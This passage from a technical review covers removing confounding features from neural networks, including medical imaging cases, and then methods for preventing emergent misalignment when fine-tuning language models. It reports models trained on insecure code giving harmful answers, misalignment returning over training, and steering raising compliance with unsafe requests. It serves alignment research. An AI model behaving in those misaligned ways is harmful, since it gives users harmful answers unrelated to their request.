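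The adjustment is undefined on the red digits because X and the label coincide. The stroke filter averages 3 for the red 0s and 6 for the 9s, so in a regression with an intercept, any coefficients a for red and b for being a 9 fit these averages perfectly if a − b = −3. The correction subtracts nothing if a = 0 and b = 3, but removes the whole gap if a = −3 and b = 0.

Software may hide the problem by using a pseudoinverse, a substitute for an inverse that does not exist. The answer then depends on how the label is coded, which is arbitrary. If the regression includes a constant column, the software attributes none of the gap to colour when the label column marks the 9s, and half of it when the label column marks the 0s.

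A few counterexamples make the equation solvable, but the estimate will be noisy. The variance of the coefficient for X is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if X and the label were uncorrelated, where r is their correlation. That factor is about 2.8 if colour matches the digit 90% of the time and 25 if it matches 99%. At 99%, more than a quarter of random batches of 128 contain no counterexample.

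### How much accuracy the correction costs

Lu and colleagues tried to stop a network from recognising actions by their background scene. They fine-tuned it on 481,000 video clips and put MDN before the output layer. The dcor² between features and scene fell from 0.307 to 0.182, but mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks the right actions, also fell, from 42.4% to 40.3%.

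The paper offers two explanations. The correction may have stopped the network from using the scene as a shortcut for predicting the action, or it may have removed useful parts of the features, since a scene is real evidence about what people are doing in it. Imprecise regression coefficients may also have contributed, since each batch had only 256 clips for estimating the effects of 50 scene columns. The validation clips cannot distinguish between these explanations, because scenes and actions are linked in the same way there as in the training clips.

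Rügamer and colleagues report similar costs for their constrained fit.

| Task | Measure | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Accuracy | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| Bank customers | Accuracy | 89.9% | 88.7% |
| Reoffending | Accuracy | 73.9% | 72.4% |
| Sex from photographs of faces | AUC | 0.831 | 0.826 |
| Health in retirement | Error (lower is better) | 0.750 | 0.789 |

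Some of each loss in accuracy is probably intended. In most of the tabular datasets, the protected features were inputs to the model, so removing their influence had to lower accuracy if they were useful for prediction.

*Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020) shows that whether a correction appears to help or hurt accuracy can depend on the test data. The study trained networks to predict the sex of 674 adolescents from brain scans, and used an adversary instead of a regression to remove the confounding feature, stage of puberty. With the correction, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.8% on all the participants, but rose from 87.3% to 88.5% on a subset in which the boys and girls had the same distribution of puberty scores.

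The correction can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for one group. In Lu and colleagues' experiment with brain scans from three sources, replacing batch normalization with MDN raised the average accuracy over four diagnoses from 45.6% to 47.5%. The share of healthy people the network classified correctly rose from 9.6% to 41.7%, but the share of people with HIV it classified correctly fell from 62.2% to 32.4%.

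### Shortcut learning as omitted variable bias

*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing the correlation with X is often the wrong goal. It treats shortcut learning as omitted variable bias. If a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, the included variables that correlate with it absorb its effect. The usual remedy in statistics is to add the missing variable as a control.

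Their theory assumes that the image and X make separate contributions to the expected outcome:

E[y | image, X] = β₀ + f(image) + g(X).

Here f is the direct effect of the image, g is the direct effect of X, and each averages zero. According to their Theorem 1, a network that sees only the image and minimises squared error will learn

f(image) + E[g(X) | image].

The second term, the bias, is the best guess at X's own effect based on the image. Suppose alcohol misuse is more common among men for social reasons. A network that can infer sex from a brain scan will then predict a higher risk for every male-looking brain, including those with no sign of the disorder. The bias disappears if the image contains no information about X, or if X has no direct effect.

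X may also affect the outcome through the image. Suppose shrinkage of the brain adds 5 points to a 70-year-old's risk score, and the average for people of that age is 3 points. Pfeuffer and colleagues split the direct effect of the image into two parts:

- The mediated part, E[f(image) | X], is what one would expect from the patient's age, here 3 points.
- The residual part, f(image) − E[f(image) | X], is what is unusual for that age, here 2 points.

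A doctor estimating the patient's risk needs all 5 points, because shrinkage matters whatever caused it, but only the 2 are useful to someone who must keep age out of the result altogether.

By Proposition 2, if a method forces predictions to average zero at every value of X, they are always at least as close to the residual effect as to the direct effect, so the mediated 3 points are lost. Some methods do not even recover the residual effect.

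Regressing X out of a finished network's predictions can leave them biased even when they no longer correlate with X. For example, two patients may both be 70 but have brains that look 75 and 65. The uncorrected network adds the risk of a 75-year-old to the first score and that of a 65-year-old to the second. Subtracting the average for age 70 then leaves the first score too high and the second too low. Adversarial training avoids this bias, but because its predictions use only the image, it can remove the mediated part exactly only if the image contains enough information to calculate that part.

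Online orthogonalization can do better in one case. Suppose the correction comes directly before a linear output, and training minimises squared error with an exact regression. With U for the features of the last hidden layer and γ for the output weights, the loss is

‖y − (I − P)Uγ‖² = ‖Py‖² + ‖(I − P)(y − Uγ)‖².

The network cannot change the first term on the right. The second term equals the loss of a network that includes X as a control variable with the best possible coefficients. This is Frisch and Waugh's result for time trends, with a network supplying the other variables. The correction still removes the mediated part, but it does not necessarily leave the bias that a post-hoc subtraction leaves. The identity does not hold for a classifier's sigmoid output or for corrections in earlier layers.

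### Colour is fully visible, age only partly

The pixels of a coloured digit determine its colour exactly, so the best estimate of g(X) is g(X) itself, and subtracting it leaves no bias. With enough data, both post-hoc removal and adversarial training can therefore recover the residual effect.

The direct effect cannot be determined for a fully visible feature, even with X as a control. Adding any function of colour to f and subtracting it from g leaves every prediction unchanged, so all versions fit the data equally well. In Pfeuffer and colleagues' simulations, estimates of the direct effect stopped converging when the image encoded X perfectly, but estimates of the residual effect were unaffected.

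On the red digits, even the residual effect is useless. A perfect shape classifier gives every red image the same output, so subtracting the average for red images leaves zero. The same is true of the 9s. The corrected network in the red-digit experiment avoided this problem because its projection acted on an early layer rather than on the predictions.

Age affects a brain scan but cannot be predicted exactly from it, so the direct effects of the image and of age can in principle be separated. Including age as a control variable can preserve the part of its effect that acts through the image, which the other methods remove.

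### The UK Biobank test

Pfeuffer and colleagues add the control after most of the training is over, because a large network trained together with a control can absorb the control's effect. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Train a network without X on one part of the data.
2. Compute its last hidden layer's features for the other part.
3. Fit a new output layer to these features and X together, with a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small.
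4. Swap the roles of the parts and average the resulting models.

For a linear output, the new weights are

γ = (UᵀMU + λI)⁻¹UᵀMy,

where M = I − P is the projection with a constant column and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The projection thus serves to estimate the weights, which the model then applies to the uncorrected features. To predict for a new person without using that person's age, the method calculates the prediction at every age in the training data and takes the average.

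One test used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, with heavy drinking as the label. Resampling created a strong link between age and drinking in the training scans and removed it from the test scans. Sex served as the legitimate signal. An uncorrected network had an AUC of 0.702 after training on age-balanced data and 0.614 after training on the confounded data.

| Method, trained on confounded data | AUC |
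|---|---|
| No correction | 0.614 |
| Age as an extra input to the network | 0.612 |
| Age regressed out of the predictions | 0.614 |
| Age regressed out of the last features, output layer refitted | 0.624 |
| LEACE on the last features, output layer refitted | 0.642 |
| Output layer retrained on balanced groups | 0.672 |
| Output layer refitted with age as a control, one split | 0.666 |
| The same, averaged over three splits | 0.686 |

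The best result recovers about four-fifths of the loss. LEACE recovers about a third, and the ordinary regression on features about a tenth.

Two details of the comparison favour the new method. First, it averages three networks, which also raised its AUC on balanced data to 0.710. With a single split, it did no better than retraining the output layer on balanced groups. Second, averaging over ages cannot help the method that regresses age out of the predictions, because the adjustment is then the same for everyone and doesn't change the ranking of patients. With each person's own age, that method scored 0.631, still far below 0.686.

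According to the appendix, the only competing method that handled age while training the whole network received age as an extra input. The test did not include MDN, P-MDN, R-MDN or an adversary, so it does not establish how online orthogonalization would have performed.

The closest evidence comes from the simulations, which included networks trained jointly with a linear control. Joint training is nearly the same as correcting the last hidden layer during training, by the identity above. These networks needed more data than the refitted ones and had larger errors at every sample size. The simulations used small images made of stripes, so the difference may be larger or smaller on brain scans.

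With refitting, if the true effect of X is curved but the control is a straight line, the network uses the image to learn the part that the line misses. In one simulation, the resulting bias grew with the amount of data. Random errors in X also leave a bias that more data does not remove.

### Post-hoc orthogonalization

Rügamer designed post-hoc orthogonalization for networks that add an ordinary regression on X to the output of a neural network. The combined model trains without correction. Afterwards, the method regresses the neural network's output on X and moves the part that X predicts into the ordinary regression, which leaves the total unchanged for every image. If the regression had a coefficient of 1 for redness and the neural network's output contained −3 × redness, the new coefficient would be −2.

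The method makes the regression coefficients interpretable, but it cannot stop a model from using a shortcut. A model that relied on colour before the change will make identical predictions after it. To blind the model, one would have to discard the part that depends on X, or regress X out of the features and refit the output layer, as in the UK Biobank test.

Rügamer compared the two versions of orthogonalization on six standard datasets. The table gives the mean squared error for three of them, shown as a range where the results for a small and a large network differed.

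| Model | Airfoil | Diabetes | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with curved effects, no network | 119 | 140 | 3.4 |
| Neural network alone | 22–23 | 58–63 | 3.2–3.3 |
| Both, corrected online | 113–115 | 120–130 | 3.4 |
| Both, corrected post hoc | 6–14 | 57 | 3.3 |

On Airfoil, the online version learned almost nothing with its neural network and ended up close to the plain regression. Rügamer attributes this to its limited flexibility. Part of the reason may be that X had too many columns for the batches, since representing a curve takes several columns per input.

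These tests show that the online correction can seriously disrupt training as well as slow it. But they measure prediction on random splits of the data, where using X is legitimate, so they don't show which version is more robust when the link between X and the label changes.

### Adversarial training

An adversary can detect any dependence it is able to learn, linear or not. *Bridging the Generalization Gap* (2018) describes an early version in which two networks share their first layers, one predicting the label and the other the confounder. Training updates the confounder network's own layers as usual, but reverses the sign of its gradient in the shared layers, so that they learn features from which the confounder is hard to predict.

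Zhao and colleagues' version, CF-Net, measures the adversary's success by the squared correlation between X and its prediction X̂. The shared layers minimise

prediction loss + λ × corr²(X, X̂),

while the adversary tries to make the correlation as large as possible. Using a correlation lets the method handle continuous features such as age. An adversary that sees every image would also penalise useful features, because anything that predicts the label helps to predict X. CF-Net therefore trains its adversary only on images with similar labels, for much the same reason that MDN adds the label to its regression.

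In one experiment, a network learned to diagnose HIV from the brain scans of 345 people, in which the patients were older on average than the healthy participants. The adversary was trained only on the healthy participants, so that it would target normal ageing but not the accelerated ageing that HIV causes. On an age-matched subset, the network's accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 68.4% for an ordinary network. It recognised 62.7% of the younger patients, up from 36.3%. When a new network was trained to predict the healthy participants' ages from the features, its predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with their true ages, compared with 0.95 using the ordinary network's features.

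When the task was to identify sex, accuracy on the matched subset depended on which group the adversary was trained on: 88.5% for boys, 84.3% for girls, and 83.3% for everybody. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on boys worked best because their puberty scores covered the full range.

Unlike a correction with stored coefficients, CF-Net does not need X for new images, but someone has to choose λ and the group. Zhao and colleagues caution that no method is guaranteed to remove the bias if the groups do not overlap on the confounder. On the red digits, for example, an adversary trained on one digit would have nothing to learn, because redness never varies within a digit.

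### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

A network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the useful features too, but weights them badly. Deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced in 2023, retrains only the last layer, using data in which every combination of X and label is equally common.

For the UK Biobank test, Pfeuffer and colleagues formed ten groups from five age bands and the two labels. They cut every group down to the size of the smallest, fitted the output layer, and averaged 20 fits. This gave an AUC of 0.672, the best of any existing method they tried. On data that were already balanced, however, the method's AUC was only 0.645, compared with 0.702 for the ordinary network, and it varied widely between runs.

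The method takes little compute and needs X only for the images used in retraining. It suits a hospital that already has a trained network and can collect a modest number of counterexamples. It becomes impractical with several confounding features, because the number of groups multiplies. A continuous feature has to be divided into bands. The method can't be used on the red digits unless someone supplies red 9s and green or blue 0s. It also can't help if the earlier layers never learned about shape.

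### Changing the images

Removing the feature from the image is usually the best solution if it doesn't damage the rest of the image, as when coloured digits are converted to greyscale. Recolouring every training digit at random would also break the link between colour and digit, and the network could still handle colour images.

*Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* (2023) applies this approach to text and calipers, the measuring marks that clinicians place on a scan. Clinicians mark the images they have chosen for measurement, so the marks can reveal an image's type. The paper compares deep networks for removing text with simpler methods that detect the marks and fill the gaps from surrounding pixels. The simpler methods did as well or better, possibly because they changed only the affected pixels, while the deep networks redrew the whole image.

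Accuracy remained slightly lower on images that had never had marks than on images with them. The cause may be image quality rather than a failure of the cleaning, because clinicians marked the best images and left the lower-quality ones unmarked. This difference in quality is a second confounder, which removing the marks does not correct.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends partly on the type and number of confounding features. *AI-based association analysis for medical imaging using latent-space geometric confounder correction* (2023) notes that methods which divide each batch into groups, such as men and women, do not suit continuous confounders. It names MDN and P-MDN as two of the few methods that can remove the joint effect of several confounders.

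The table gives a reasonable first choice for common situations. Few studies have compared these methods on the same data, so the chosen method still needs to be tested against an uncorrected network on counterfactual images.

| Situation | First choice | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The feature occupies known pixels or channels | Change the images | Other traces of the feature may remain |
| X and the label coincide in the training data | Collect or create counterexamples | Without them, no method can reliably separate X from the label |
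| A trained network exists, X has few categories, and every combination with the label is available | Retrain the last layer on balanced groups | The smallest group limits the amount of data |
| X is only partly visible, and changes in the image that go with X should still count | Refit the last layer with X as a control | Needs separate data for the refit and the right form for X's effect |
| X has several columns or is continuous, and one can train the network from scratch | Online orthogonalization, with the label in the regression | Needs good coefficients and, usually, X for new images |
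| Predictions must not vary with X on average, even if the link with the label is real | Constrained fit of the output layer | Loses legitimate information |
| Non-linear traces of X are the main concern, and X varies within each label | Adversarial training within one label | Hard to tune, and a new probe may still find X |
| X will be unknown for new images | Adversarial training or retraining on balanced groups | Both still need X during training |
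| The aim is to interpret a regression combined with a network | Post-hoc orthogonalization | Predictions stay the same, including any shortcut |

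## Applying the idea when fine-tuning language models

In the red-digit experiment, every image is labeled as red or not red. Such labels are rarely available when fine-tuning a language model (training an already capable model further on a smaller dataset), because the unwanted feature is often a concept like malice or political slant. Researchers therefore look for a direction that represents the concept in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or part of a word). They then remove that direction at every training step.

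Most of this research concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 6,000 code samples with hidden security flaws, and the models began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that this largely stopped when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the problem as shortcut learning. Every training example combines the task with a malicious persona, and the model learns both.

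Labelling the examples would not help here. Since all of them are malicious, X would be a column of ones, and the regression would subtract each feature's average over the batch. That would also remove what the examples share by being code.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Their method, CAFT, works roughly as follows:

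1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and compare its activations with those of the original model.
2. Extract candidate directions, either with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, or with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.
3. Choose the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
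4. Fine-tune the original model again, projecting these directions out of its activations at every step.
5. Switch the projection off and test the model.

For one direction v of length 1, the projection replaces the activations h of each token with

h̃ = h − (h·v)v.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list CAFT's results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Success on the training task means writing insecure code, which the original model already did 39.9% of the time.

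| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on the training task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE | 2.4% | 87.3% |

The PCA version removed seven-eighths of the misalignment and kept 83% of the model's gain on the task. The SAE version kept slightly more of that gain but removed only 40% of the misalignment, so the choice of directions matters a great deal. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that CAFT reduced misalignment about sixfold on a second model, Mistral-Small-24B.

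### The same steps as for the red digits

| Step | Red digits | CAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the feature | A colour label for every image | A few directions that someone has chosen |
| Correct | Subtract what colour predicts, using the whole batch | Subtract the component along each direction, one token at a time |
| Place the correction | After the first convolution | In middle layers |
| Predict | Rerun the regression, use stored coefficients or switch the correction off | Switch the correction off |
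| Test | Green and blue 0s | Questions unrelated to code |

An early layer can detect colour because it is present in the pixels, but a model has to work out the meaning of a whole passage before it can detect malice. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) choose a middle layer in *BLOCK-EM* because earlier work found the most useful high-level features there.

Regression on X corrects every feature, whereas CAFT removes only the directions someone has found. The model can still use any other directions that carry the concept.

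Switching the correction off is less risky for CAFT than for the digits, probably because the next layer then responds to the concept as it did before fine-tuning. If that layer computes Wh̃, a step of gradient descent changes W by a multiple of gh̃ᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. Because h̃ᵀv = 0, the step leaves Wv unchanged. The digit network started from random weights, so it had no sensible earlier response to return to. The argument is only approximate for real language models, which rescale activations between layers. Many experiments also use LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of W itself.

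CAFT depends as heavily as the digit experiment on a test where the link in the training data no longer holds. Held-out coding requests would show only whether the model had learned to write insecure code, much as a network can score well on the red validation 0s by using colour. General questions reveal the wider problem, but someone has to suspect it before writing them.

### Projection with other directions

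Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version that used a single direction derived from a fine-tuned model's misaligned answers. They projected out this direction while training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with LoRA, then tested the model without the projection. Of its coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% for a control trained with a random direction projected out. The model wrote insecure code almost as often as the control (8.0% against 10.4%). Misalignment also fell in two more training runs, but was not eliminated.

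Nadaf found directions without first training a misaligned model. Nadaf ran the original model on the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, and took the directions from the differences in activations. Projecting them out during fine-tuning on harmful advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

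However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was meant to learn, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf cautions that the projection may have removed the model's ability to play a bad character at all. The experiment therefore shows that the projection prevents misalignment, but not that it separates the unwanted concept from the task.

It also supports correcting during training. When Nadaf applied the projection only to the finished model's activations, it removed just 36% of the misalignment.

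### Note templates and political slant

Insecure code is an unusual training task because the desired skill is itself harmful. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) examines a more conventional shortcut in models that predict from discharge notes whether intensive-care patients will die within 30 days. Such models can rely on templates, separators and standard phrases that reflect a hospital's habits rather than a patient's condition.

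Mu and Chen trained an SAE with 8,192 features, and a language model labelled each one from the passages that activated it most. They then subtracted the features labelled as artefacts during fine-tuning:

h̃ = h − Σ zⱼwⱼ,

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j and wⱼ its direction. Unlike CAFT's projection, this removes only the amount that the SAE attributes to the feature. The correction also stays on after training.

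The corrected models predicted deaths better than ordinary fine-tuned ones. But the training and test notes came from the same collection of 49,832 notes, though from different patients. The templates probably predict death in the test notes too, so better accuracy is weak evidence that the corrected models rely less on the templates. Testing the models on notes from another hospital would be more direct.

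Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested for political slant with data that did break the link. They fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it right-leaning, and then asked the model about topics such as immigration and gun control. The probability of a right-leaning answer rose from 0.336 to 0.473. Projecting a discovered direction out of the activations reduced that probability only to 0.459.

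Their own method, GRASP, reduced it to 0.397 by correcting the weight updates instead of the activations. It first fine-tunes the model normally and takes the largest component of each weight matrix's change, written uvᵀ for two vectors u and v of length 1. It then starts again and removes that component from every gradient g:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ,

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The model can still use what it already knew about the concept, but cannot strengthen its reliance along that component. GRASP's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 for substance, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning. The original model scored 1.69, however, so on both measures it would have been better not to fine-tune at all.

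When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, GRASP eliminated misaligned answers and kept 97% of the gain on the task. Nadaf's attempt to correct gradients had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the correction. These results are compatible because Nadaf took the directions from activations, while GRASP takes them from weight changes. The directions in which a model represents a persona may differ from those in which training changes its weights.

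### Can the model relearn the concept?

Training can get around a correction by using directions it does not cover. BLOCK-EM gives the clearest evidence. Ustaomeroglu and Qu selected 20 SAE features that could both cause misalignment in a normal model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then added a penalty whenever fine-tuning moved these features in the harmful direction relative to the original model. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is proportional to

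ReLU(z − z₀)²,

where z is its current strength and z₀ its strength in the original model. Over six kinds of harmful training data, misalignment fell by an average of 93% after one epoch, while performance on the training task fell by about 4%.

With more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. To find out how, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the penalised one, but misalignment still came back. It disappeared when they replaced the penalised layer's activations with the original model's, so training had evidently changed the model along new directions at or before that layer. They searched the layer again and found other features that could cause misalignment. Penalising these as well kept the misalignment rate lower.

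A penalty is weaker than a projection, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw a similar return when they projected a labelled direction out of the gradients. Misalignment rose from 0.6% after one epoch to 3.3% after two. With GRASP's directions, it was still zero after three epochs. Nadaf also saw no return in a second epoch, though that model had not learned its training task. The risk of a return therefore seems to depend on how completely the chosen directions cover the concept, and a good result after one epoch does not rule it out.

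### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's work on persona vectors, proposed what looks like the opposite of CAFT. Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe the calculation. The persona vector e is the model's average activation when a prompt tells it to be evil, minus its average when a prompt tells it to be helpful. Training then uses

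h̃ = h + αe,

where α sets the strength. Since the addition already supplies the trait, the weights have less reason to change in order to produce it.

Kaczér and colleagues compared this with other defences on a 7-billion-parameter model. One alternative adds 5% of ordinary question-and-answer data, chosen because misaligned models predict it much worse than an aligned model does. Each table cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers, first to general questions and then to questions like those in the training data.

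| Training data | No defence | Steering | Added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.1 / 51.3 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 1.8 / 6.2 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

Steering reduced general misalignment by an average of 96.6%, but on three of the four datasets it also prevented much of the narrow learning. The added data reduced misalignment by 94.3% and preserved the narrow behaviour. This data works like green 0s in the digit experiment, since it shows the model good behaviour outside the training topic. Each figure comes from a single run.

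Steering failed badly in reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for correct answers instead of imitating examples. Ordinary training raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%. When training included steering with an evil persona vector at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38%.

Preventative steering worked better for teaching new facts, which can also make a model more likely to hallucinate. In Chen and Arditi's *follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on 1,000 recent facts from about 6% to 93%. Steering during training brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Steering the finished model enough to achieve the same reduction left accuracy at 37%.

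The direction may also affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added a hallucination vector while training three models on data that encourage hallucination. On one of them, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score was still 77.3%. But with a sycophancy vector, the largest model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark and did not change on another. None of these side effects showed up in scores for general knowledge and coherence.

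Whether steering adds or subtracts a direction also matters. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a misalignment direction while training on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in a larger one. Random directions caused no increase. Their explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction by pushing the activations further along the direction. Training can't compensate for a projection this way, because a projection removes the whole component along the direction, however large.

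Stopping training earlier may achieve much of the benefit without orthogonalizing against any direction. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved a checkpoint every few steps in seven runs that ended in misalignment. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared, though in one run the model had learned only 75%. Early stopping also depends on knowing what to look for, because choosing the checkpoint requires a test for misalignment.

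### Labelled features or discovered directions?

Regression is still an option in a language model when each training example is labeled for the confounding trait and the labels vary, as with the hospital that produced a clinical note. However, it usually needs labels for new text too. A discovered direction is more practical when all the training examples share the trait, or when labels will be missing later.

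The main weakness of a discovered direction is that it may be unclear what it represents. Nadaf's directions overlapped considerably with a direction associated with the model's normal assistant behaviour, so the projection might have worked by disrupting that behaviour. When Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the experiment, misalignment was still zero. GRASP can find a feature that nobody has named, but it identifies only the dominant change in the weights, and a person still has to judge whether that change is unwanted.

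Anyone using a discovered direction should therefore compare it with random directions, train for more than one epoch, and test both the intended task and behaviour that the direction was not supposed to affect.
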